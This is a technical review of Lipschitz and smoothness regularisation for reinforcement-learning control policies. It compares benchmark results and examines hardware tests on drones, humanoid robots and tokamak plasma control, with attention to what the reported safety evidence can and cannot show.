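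- The old measure of difference between two action distributions levels off when they are far apart. Its gradient then vanishes where the policy most needs smoothing. The new version uses a measure without an upper limit, a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- The old penalty averaged over all test points, although a Lipschitz constraint is about the worst one. The new version gives large violations more weight.

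For the third change, they replaced the average penalty with T · log Σ exp(ℓᵢ/T), where ℓᵢ is the penalty at point i and T is the average penalty in the batch. If four points have a penalty of 0.5 and one has a penalty of 3, T is 1. The worst point then gets about 75 per cent of the weight in the gradient, compared with 20 per cent under a plain average. This moves training closer to a worst-case limit, but only for the sampled points.

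Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the revised method on a double pendulum, a Hopper with a larger penalty on large actions and a swimming chain with 14 joints, using two base algorithms and 20 seeds. They added noise to the observations and measured smoothness by the average squared change in action per step, so their figures can't be compared with the smoothness scores above. The revised method was smoother than the unregularised policy in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and performed better in all but one, the Hopper with one of the algorithms. Adding any one of the three changes to the old method made little difference, while removing one from the revised method usually made it clearly worse.

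In the same tests, the gradient penalty of Lipschitz-constrained policies caused jitter on the double pendulum with one algorithm. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute this to the penalty smoothing the policy only in an extremely small region around each state, so noise can push the observation outside that region. They tuned the penalty's weight only on the double pendulum, so its weaker results on the other tasks may partly reflect tuning. In a separate test on Ant, stronger settings of the revised method made the robot move more smoothly but more slowly.

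### Why the rankings differ

New methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. ASAP had the lowest smoothness score in 9 of 12 cases in its own paper, and DAMPER and PAVE each had the lowest in 8 of 12 in theirs. PAVE, by Lee and colleagues, smooths the critic instead of the policy. The three papers used the same six tasks, so their results can be compared. The table gives smoothness scores for Hopper with SAC from all three and from the CATS study.

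| Who ran the test | No smoothing | CAPS | Grad-CAPS | ASAP | Own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Hwang | 0.856 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 0.498 | ASAP itself |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.773 | 0.660 | 0.581 | 0.404 | PAVE: 0.556 |
| Ko and colleagues | 0.708 | 0.653 | 0.494 | 0.637 | DAMPER: 0.571 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 1.507 | 1.235 | 0.898 | 0.655 | CATS: 0.259 |

ASAP reduced the score by 48 per cent in Lee and colleagues' test but by only 10 per cent in Ko and colleagues'. Ko and colleagues followed the PAVE code, and both groups used the same activation function and five seeds, so the difference must come from chance or from some detail missing from the descriptions. Kwak and Hwang also took part in the PAVE and CATS studies, so Ko and colleagues' test is the only outside check in the table. Among the methods other than DAMPER in that test, the 2024 method Grad-CAPS was the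 smoothest in six of twelve cases, PAVE in three, CAPS in two and ASAP in one.

Tuning explains part of the disagreement. The unsmoothed SAC policy in the CATS study oscillated about twice as much as the ones in the other three studies. Ahn and colleagues took their SAC settings from a public library of tuned hyperparameters, while the penalty weights for the older methods came from the ASAP experiments. A weight that suits one starting policy may be too small for another. Ko and colleagues tried 20 different weights for a plain temporal penalty with TD3. On LunarLander, Ant and Hopper, some of these weights gave a higher return and a lower score than several of the specialised methods. Carefully tuning one weight can therefore matter more than using a more elaborate penalty.

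The effect of a smoothing method also depends on the base algorithm. In tests by Lee and colleagues, ASAP made LunarLander policies rougher with TD3, raising the score from 1.809 to 2.055, but much smoother with SAC, lowering it from 0.434 to 0.183. PAVE produced the smoothest policies on all six tasks with TD3, while ASAP produced the smoothest on the three walking tasks with SAC. Lee and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies, such as those trained with TD3, are more likely to follow sharp irregularities in the critic, which would make smoothing the critic more useful with TD3.

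The purpose of the controller can also change which method looks best. In the humanoid tests of *Athena-WBC*, CAPS followed the reference motions most accurately, but Grad-CAPS suppressed high frequencies more consistently. CAPS reduced high-frequency energy relative to the comparison controller in only 584 of the 4,319 motion clips. The paper attributes this weak suppression to CAPS at the tested penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might change the result.

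### Policies with a built-in Lipschitz bound

All the methods above encourage smoothness during training. In 2024, Barbara and colleagues used a pendulum and the video game Pong to test networks that satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound by construction.

The task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. An unconstrained policy learned sharp boundaries at which the motor torque changes sign. A policy built from sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 4 changed the torque more gradually and achieved almost the same return (−157 against −153). When observations arrived 0.1 seconds late, or when an attacker chose small errors to lower the return as much as possible, the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright but the unconstrained one could not. Robustness generally improved as the bound became smaller, but at a bound of 3 the policy did worse even without disturbances. The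 best policy for this task is known to be abrupt, so a very small bound excludes every good approximation to it.

In Pong, the policy received images of the game and chose paddle movements. Scores range from −21 (worst) to +21 (perfect). Barbara and colleagues tried bounds of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100 with four types of layer, and searched for the smallest disturbance that made each policy lose. The table shows some of the averages. Larger numbers in the last two columns mean the policy was harder to beat.

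| Network | Bound | Average result | Random noise needed to beat it | Attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | Already losing | Already losing |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 |
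| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

With a bound of 10, the sandwich network gave up less than one point and withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the unconstrained network could. A spectrally normalised network with the same bound lost nearly every point. The steepest response a search found in that network was 2.78, against 6.90 in the sandwich network, so it used much less of the sensitivity that the bound allowed. Small bounds slowed training, so the sandwich networks with a bound of 5 might have improved with more time.

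A smaller Lipschitz constant did not always make a policy harder to beat. With a bound of 60, the spectrally normalised network won by only 1.2 points on average, so even a slight disturbance could make it lose. An attack of size 9.8 was enough to beat it, half the size the unconstrained network could withstand, although its steepest measured response was about 30 times smaller than the unconstrained network's.

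*TACO* (2025) later applied a similar limit to robots, capping the Lipschitz constant of every layer in a policy for acrobatic drone flight. If each layer has a cap of k, a four-layer network has a bound proportional to k⁴, so lowering k by 10 per cent lowers the bound by about 34 per cent. This bound is a product of layer norms, the kind that performed worst in Pong, so a developer using it should check how much the cap reduces performance.

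### What average results can hide

The return and smoothness score in these experiments don't count safety violations. In Hopper, a fall ends the run and lowers the return, but a policy with a high average return can still fall in a few runs. Collisions and excessive motor loads may not affect the return unless the task's designer included them in the reward. A developer who sets a limit on such events has to count them separately.

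Averages over sampled states can also hide steep responses. In the CATS test on Hopper, the average squared difference between actions was 0.006. The policy controls three joints, each with commands from −1 to 1, so the largest possible squared difference is 3 × 2² = 12. The average would therefore be 0.006 if one pair of actions in 2,000 differed by the full range in all three joints and the actions in every other pair were identical.

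Tests with random noise don't show what the worst error of the same size could do. The Hopper policy takes 11 sensor readings as input. Suppose it is equally sensitive to all of them, and each can be wrong by up to σ. If all the errors push the action in the same direction, the total effect is 11 times that of a single error of size σ. If the errors are random and independent, the total is typically about 1.9 times that of a single error of size σ, because most of them cancel. The worst case is nearly six times larger than the typical one, and random tests will almost never produce it. A miscalibrated sensor can also repeat the same error at every step, while the errors in the CATS tests changed each time.

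Weak noise may not distinguish the methods. On Walker, PAVE's return stayed near 5,550 while the noise increased tenfold, and Lee and colleagues therefore describe it as invariant to noise. But the unsmoothed policy's return fell by only about 3 per cent over the same range.

The attacks in the Pong and pendulum experiments are a harder test than random noise, but not necessarily the worst case. In Pong, the attacker tried to change the network's output as much as possible at each step, without calculating which change would lose the game. The certified Lipschitz bound also covers changes the attacker missed, but it does not guarantee that the policy will win. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) presents a theorem that relates a policy's local Lipschitz constant to how much a bounded attacker can reduce the policy's return. The theorem assumes Lipschitz limits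 on the machine's dynamics and on the reward, and a fall that abruptly ends a run can violate them.

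## Tests on physical robots

A simulated motor can usually produce any torque instantly. Shin and colleagues point out that policies trained in such simulations come to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't produce. Real robots also have joint friction, electronic delays, motors that heat up, and sensor errors that don't match the simulator's noise model. A policy that is smooth in simulation therefore may not be smooth on a physical robot.

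### Drone flights

Mysore and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a quadrotor whose policy had to match the rotation rates a pilot commanded. They trained ten policies with CAPS, their penalty on changes in the action, and compared them with the best policy from the earlier Neuroflight pipeline. They also flew a PID controller, the standard engineering design, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The table gives smoothness scores multiplied by 1,000 (lower is smoother).

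| Controller | Score in simulation | Score in flight | Current in flight (A) | Tracking error in flight (°/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.29 | 0.4 | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| Neuroflight | 3.23 | 4.3 | 22.87 | 5.19 |
| Temporal penalty only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.59 | 7.82 |
| Spatial penalty only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 14.85 |
| CAPS (both) | 0.021 | 0.16 | 4.86 | 9.28 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the smoothness score by 96 per cent and the current by 79 per cent. The tracking error rose by about 80 per cent, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. They also report less motor heating and wear, but in flight they measured current, not temperature.

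In simulation, policies trained with only the temporal penalty were about five times smoother than the PID controller, but in flight they were nearly three times rougher. This fits Mysore and colleagues' expectation that the spatial penalty would matter on real hardware. In the Franka arm tests, however, the purely temporal CATS was about as smooth as CAPS. The benefit of a spatial penalty may therefore depend on the machine.

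The simulator also didn't fully model the drone's dynamics. CAPS policies trained only to track the pilot's commands used less than a fifth of the motors' range, but the real drone needed roughly 30 per cent thrust to counter gravity. Mysore and colleagues therefore added a reward for keeping thrust above a minimum before they flew the drone.

All ten CAPS policies could fly, while only a handful of the Neuroflight policies could. With ten successes out of ten, we can be 99 per cent confident only that the training procedure fails less than 37 per cent of the time. The paper does not state the number of flights. The comparison also mixes two changes, because CAPS added smoothing and replaced Neuroflight's elaborate rewards with simple ones. A policy with the simple rewards and no smoothing would have separated their effects, but the flight results don't include one.

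### Walking humanoids

Chen and colleagues tested Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) on humanoid robots. LCP penalises the policy's gradient during training. They compared it with other smoothing methods in simulation. In the results below, jitter is the third derivative of the action with respect to time, and return measures only how well the robot followed its speed and turning commands.

| Method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
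|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| LCP, penalty weight 0.002 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| LCP, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 16.1 |

LCP matched hand-designed smoothness rewards on energy and return, with less jitter. The policy in the last row is smooth mainly because the robot had become sluggish, with joints moving at about a quarter of the speed in the row above. A weight of 0.001 gave a jitter of 3.7, only 15 per cent more than the recommended weight of 0.002 gave, but Chen and colleagues warn that policies with this weight can develop jitter that is dangerous on a real robot. A modest difference in average jitter in simulation can therefore matter a great deal on hardware.

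LCP policies were then tested on two versions of the Fourier GR1, the Unitree H1 and the Berkeley Humanoid, which is 0.85 m tall. The robots walked on smooth, soft and rough ground. Action jitter hardly varied with the terrain, staying between 1.11 and 1.20 on the GR1 and H1 and between 1.56 and 1.66 on the Berkeley Humanoid. The policies could therefore walk on real robots and remain smooth. The hardware measurements include no other method, so they can't establish whether LCP was better than an alternative. They also leave out energy, tracking accuracy and falls.

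Shin and colleagues used spectral normalisation to limit the Lipschitz constant of a policy for TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kg. A policy trained without such regularisation failed to walk on the real robot. Their smoother policy followed its commands less accurately, and the smoothness measures did not always predict how much the hardware vibrated. A developer therefore can't choose the safest policy by smoothness score alone.

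Panchal and colleagues used a Unitree G1 robot to compare DeCap, which trains with separate motion limits for the upper and lower body, with a policy trained with smoothness rewards and one trained with a single set of limits for the whole body. They ran each method three times on the same walking route. Compared with smoothness rewards, DeCap reduced the average rate of change of the arm commands from 0.25 to 0.10 rad/s, average arm acceleration from 3.82 to 1.75 rad/s², and leg energy by 27 per cent. The rate of change of the leg commands was almost the same, at 1.03 against 1.04 rad/s, which is consistent with DeCap's looser limits on the legs.

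On average, the arm commands changed at only 2 per cent of the 5 rad/s limit, but the robot may still have exceeded it at times. In simulation, at least one upper-body joint exceeded the limit in 0.12 per cent of time steps, or about once in a run of 1,000 steps.

Panchal and colleagues also attached motion sensors to the robot's head, torso and wrist and walked it over carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. DeCap reduced the wrist's rotation by 18 to 33 per cent compared with smoothness rewards. The improvement elsewhere was less certain. On gravel, for example, the head's rotation fell from 0.61 ± 0.39 to 0.56 ± 0.30 rad/s, a difference much smaller than the variation within either method.

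The most direct evidence about safety comes from a test in which the robot carried a 1.2 kg load in its right hand, which it had not done in training. DeCap completed all its runs without help, while an operator had to step in to keep the robot stable under the baseline policy. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or interventions. The hardware comparison did not include LCP. In simulation, LCP's lower-body acceleration exceeded the limits in 2.09 per cent of time steps, against 0.16 per cent for DeCap. But DeCap's training penalised it for approaching these limits, while LCP's training did not use them.

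### Why the smoothest policy is not the softest

A robot that touches people or fragile objects should give way when something pushes it. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura worked out how this softness depends on the policy Jacobian. Their policy outputs an action a 50 times a second. Multiplying a by a fixed action scale α gives the target for the joint angles q, and a low-level controller applies the torque

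τ = K_p(αa − q) − K_d · dq/dt.

The first term acts like a spring of stiffness K_p that pulls the joints towards the target, and the second acts like a damper.

Suppose a push displaces the joints by a small amount δq. The policy observes this and changes its action by J·δq, where J is the part of the policy Jacobian that concerns joint positions. The target therefore moves by αJ·δq, and the torque changes by

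δτ = K_p(αJ·δq − δq) = −K_p(I − αJ)·δq,

where I is the identity matrix. The joints behave like a spring with an equivalent stiffness of

K_eq ≈ K_p(I − αJ).

The table shows this calculation for one joint with K_p = 100 N·m/rad and α = 0.25, the action scale that He and Nakamura used. A push displaces the joint by 0.1 rad.

| Policy Jacobian J | Movement of the target (rad) | Resisting torque (N·m) | Equivalent stiffness (N·m/rad) |
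|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | 15 | 150 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| 3.2 | 0.08 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy with a Jacobian of zero is as smooth as possible, but it leaves the low-level stiffness of 100 unchanged. To make the joint softer, the policy has to move the target in the direction of the push, which requires a larger Jacobian. An ordinary Lipschitz bound of 2 allows any stiffness between 50 and 150, and tightening it brings the stiffness closer to 100. In their experiments, He and Nakamura could not reduce the ordinary bound much below 2 without making the robot unstable.

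### From a stiffness limit to a limit on the Jacobian

If the magnitude of the joint's stiffness may be at most 20 N·m/rad, then 100·|1 − 0.25J| ≤ 20, so J must lie between 3.2 and 4.8. The limit therefore sets a minimum sensitivity as well as a maximum, and a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 2 can't satisfy it. Because the limit restricts only the magnitude, it also allows J = 4.8, where the stiffness is −20 N·m/rad and the motor pushes the joint further from its original position.

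A whole robot needs different limits in different directions. In their "compliance" setting, He and Nakamura allowed the robot's centre of mass a stiffness of at most 200 N/m horizontally but 20,000 N/m vertically. To convert such limits into limits on the joints, they used compliance, the inverse of stiffness. If J_x is the matrix of derivatives of the centre of mass, or of a hand, with respect to the joint angles, then

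C_x = J_x C_q J_xᵀ,

where C_q is the compliance of the joints and C_x is the resulting compliance of the body part. This gives a matrix K_max that limits joint stiffness by direction. Since J_x changes with the robot's posture and with which feet are on the ground, K_max changes too.

He and Nakamura write K_max as LLᵀ and require

‖L⁻¹K_p(I − αJ)‖ ≤ 1.

This formula has inconsistent units. With one joint, L is the square root of K_max, so a limit of 20 N·m/rad would permit a stiffness of only about 4.5. The form ‖L⁻¹K_p(I − αJ)L⁻ᵀ‖ ≤ 1 avoids the problem and gives the intended limit of 20.

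The training loss penalises the squared amount by which the norm exceeds 1, averaged over sampled observations. Like other average penalties, this doesn't enforce the limit everywhere. For example, if someone bends the robot's arm into a position that never occurred in training, the penalty was never applied to the stiffness in that position.

Their policy reads the robot's state from five time steps, but the penalty uses the Jacobian for only one. A steady pull eventually shifts all five readings, so the robot's resistance to it depends on the policy's combined response to them. Chen and colleagues found a related problem with LCP, where penalising only the response to the current observation produced more than twice as much jitter as penalising the response to the whole history.

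### What delay and friction change

The equivalent stiffness applies only after the policy has responded. The policy runs at 50 steps a second, so the target can stay fixed for up to 20 milliseconds after an impact, while the joint has its full low-level stiffness of 100. A policy that is soft under a steady push may do little to reduce the first peak of force in a collision.

Delay can also make a soft policy noisy. Suppose the joint sensor's error alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 rad from one policy step to the next. Without delay, the torque error for a policy with J = 3.2 is 100 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.01 = 0.2 N·m. If the policy responds one step late, its correction has the wrong sign, and the torque error rises to 100 × (1 + 0.8) × 0.01 = 1.8 N·m. With J = 0, the torque error is 1 N·m with or without the delay.

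Lower stiffness also increases the position error that friction causes. If a joint needs 2 N·m to start moving, it can stop 0.02 rad from its intended position with a stiffness of 100 N·m/rad, and 0.1 rad away with a stiffness of 20 N·m/rad. At the end of a half-metre arm, these errors are 1 cm and 5 cm.

### Pulling, impact and stepping on foam

He and Nakamura first tested the hand in simulation with a steady downward load of 40 N. With the stiffness limit set to 1,000 N/m, the measured stiffness was about 1,000 N/m. With the limit set to 200 N/m, it was about 400 N/m, twice the limit, so the hand moved about 10 cm instead of at least 20 cm. In a separate simulated stepping test, the calculated joint stiffness stayed within its limit in the directions they sampled. This suggests that the calculation does not fully predict the response to a steady load.

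The researchers also pulled the hand of a physical Unitree G1, but the paper gives no measurements from this test. It does give them for two other hardware tests. In one, they tied a 2.5 kg weight to the robot's right hand with a rope and dropped it. In the other, the robot stepped repeatedly onto a foam pad.

| Test | Measure | Stiffness-limited policy | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
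| Impact | Time for the hand to settle | 1.2 s | 2.4 s | −50% |
| Impact | Energy of vertical hand motion between 5 and 100 Hz | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.0 × 10⁻⁸ | −90% |
| Foam | Rotation, root mean square | 0.247 | 0.472 | −48% |
| Foam | Rotation, range | 0.726 | 1.433 | −49% |
| Foam | Horizontal acceleration, root mean square | 3.885 | 4.859 | −20% |
| Foam | Horizontal acceleration, range | 12.66 | 13.80 | −8% |

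The softer policy clearly oscillated less in these tests. However, the ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they exclude the highest and lowest 5% of readings. The paper also doesn't report the drop height or the peak force on the hand, and the peak force would matter most to someone the robot hit.

The baseline was easy to beat because He and Nakamura had removed its penalty on action jitter and cut its penalties on joint velocity, acceleration and torque to a tenth of their usual weight. They compared the new method with an ordinary Lipschitz bound only in simulation, so the hardware results can't separate the benefit of limiting stiffness from the benefit of smoothing in general. They also don't state how many hardware trials they ran.

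The simulated walking test, with 1,024 copies of the robot, doesn't establish whether limiting stiffness uses more or less energy than the ordinary bound. Average energy use was 7.58 for the baseline, 5.09 for the ordinary bound and between 4.77 and 4.99 for the stiffness-limited policies. These averages contradict the paper's text, which says that limiting stiffness used more energy than the ordinary bound. The standard deviations, between about 3 and 11, are much larger than the difference between the two methods.

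### Plasma control

Learned controllers also run on tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists five tokamaks on which reinforcement learning has controlled the magnets. In a tokamak with a tall, narrow plasma, any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless the coils correct it, so a controller that sent a constant command would lose control of the plasma.

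*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned policy took over vertical control in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma steady while active. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically between 1 and 5 mm, similar to that of the machine's PID controller. It also used less coil effort, though that alone does not show that its commands were smooth.

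Xing and colleagues also report that 38 per cent of 251 earlier discharges ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, usually after uncontrolled vertical movement. At that rate, the chance of ten discharges all avoiding a disruption would be less than 1 per cent. But the learned policy controlled the plasma for only part of each discharge, and holding the plasma steady for that period is easier than completing a discharge without a disruption. The figures therefore can't show that the policy reduced the disruption rate.

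In a tokamak, lower control effort can even coincide with less clearance between the plasma and the wall. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a discharge on the DIII-D tokamak with more heating than the case used for training. The policy kept the centre of the plasma on target but produced 15 per cent less total coil current. The lower current and higher plasma pressure let the plasma expand, and its outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

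Subbotin and colleagues changed how they modelled plasma pressure during training, and the new controllers did better. Over 11 discharges, one of them usually kept the average deviation from the target shape below 1.2 cm. These statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each discharge, so they leave out any larger errors earlier.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

Chen and colleagues measured three types of humanoid robot on three terrains with three policies, for ten seconds of walking per combination, or 4.5 minutes in total. If falls happen at a constant rate, 4.5 minutes without a fall would give 99 per cent confidence only that the robots fall less than about once a minute. Showing with the same confidence that they fall less than once in an eight-hour shift would take about 37 hours of walking without a fall. The researchers' project page includes videos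 of failures but no failure rate.

Longer tests on humanoids would still need to record falls, operator interventions and peak contact forces, comparing smoothed and unsmoothed policies on the same robot with the same commands. Researchers documented the Franka arm's missed targets and the warehouse robot's collision because they checked whether each robot completed its task.
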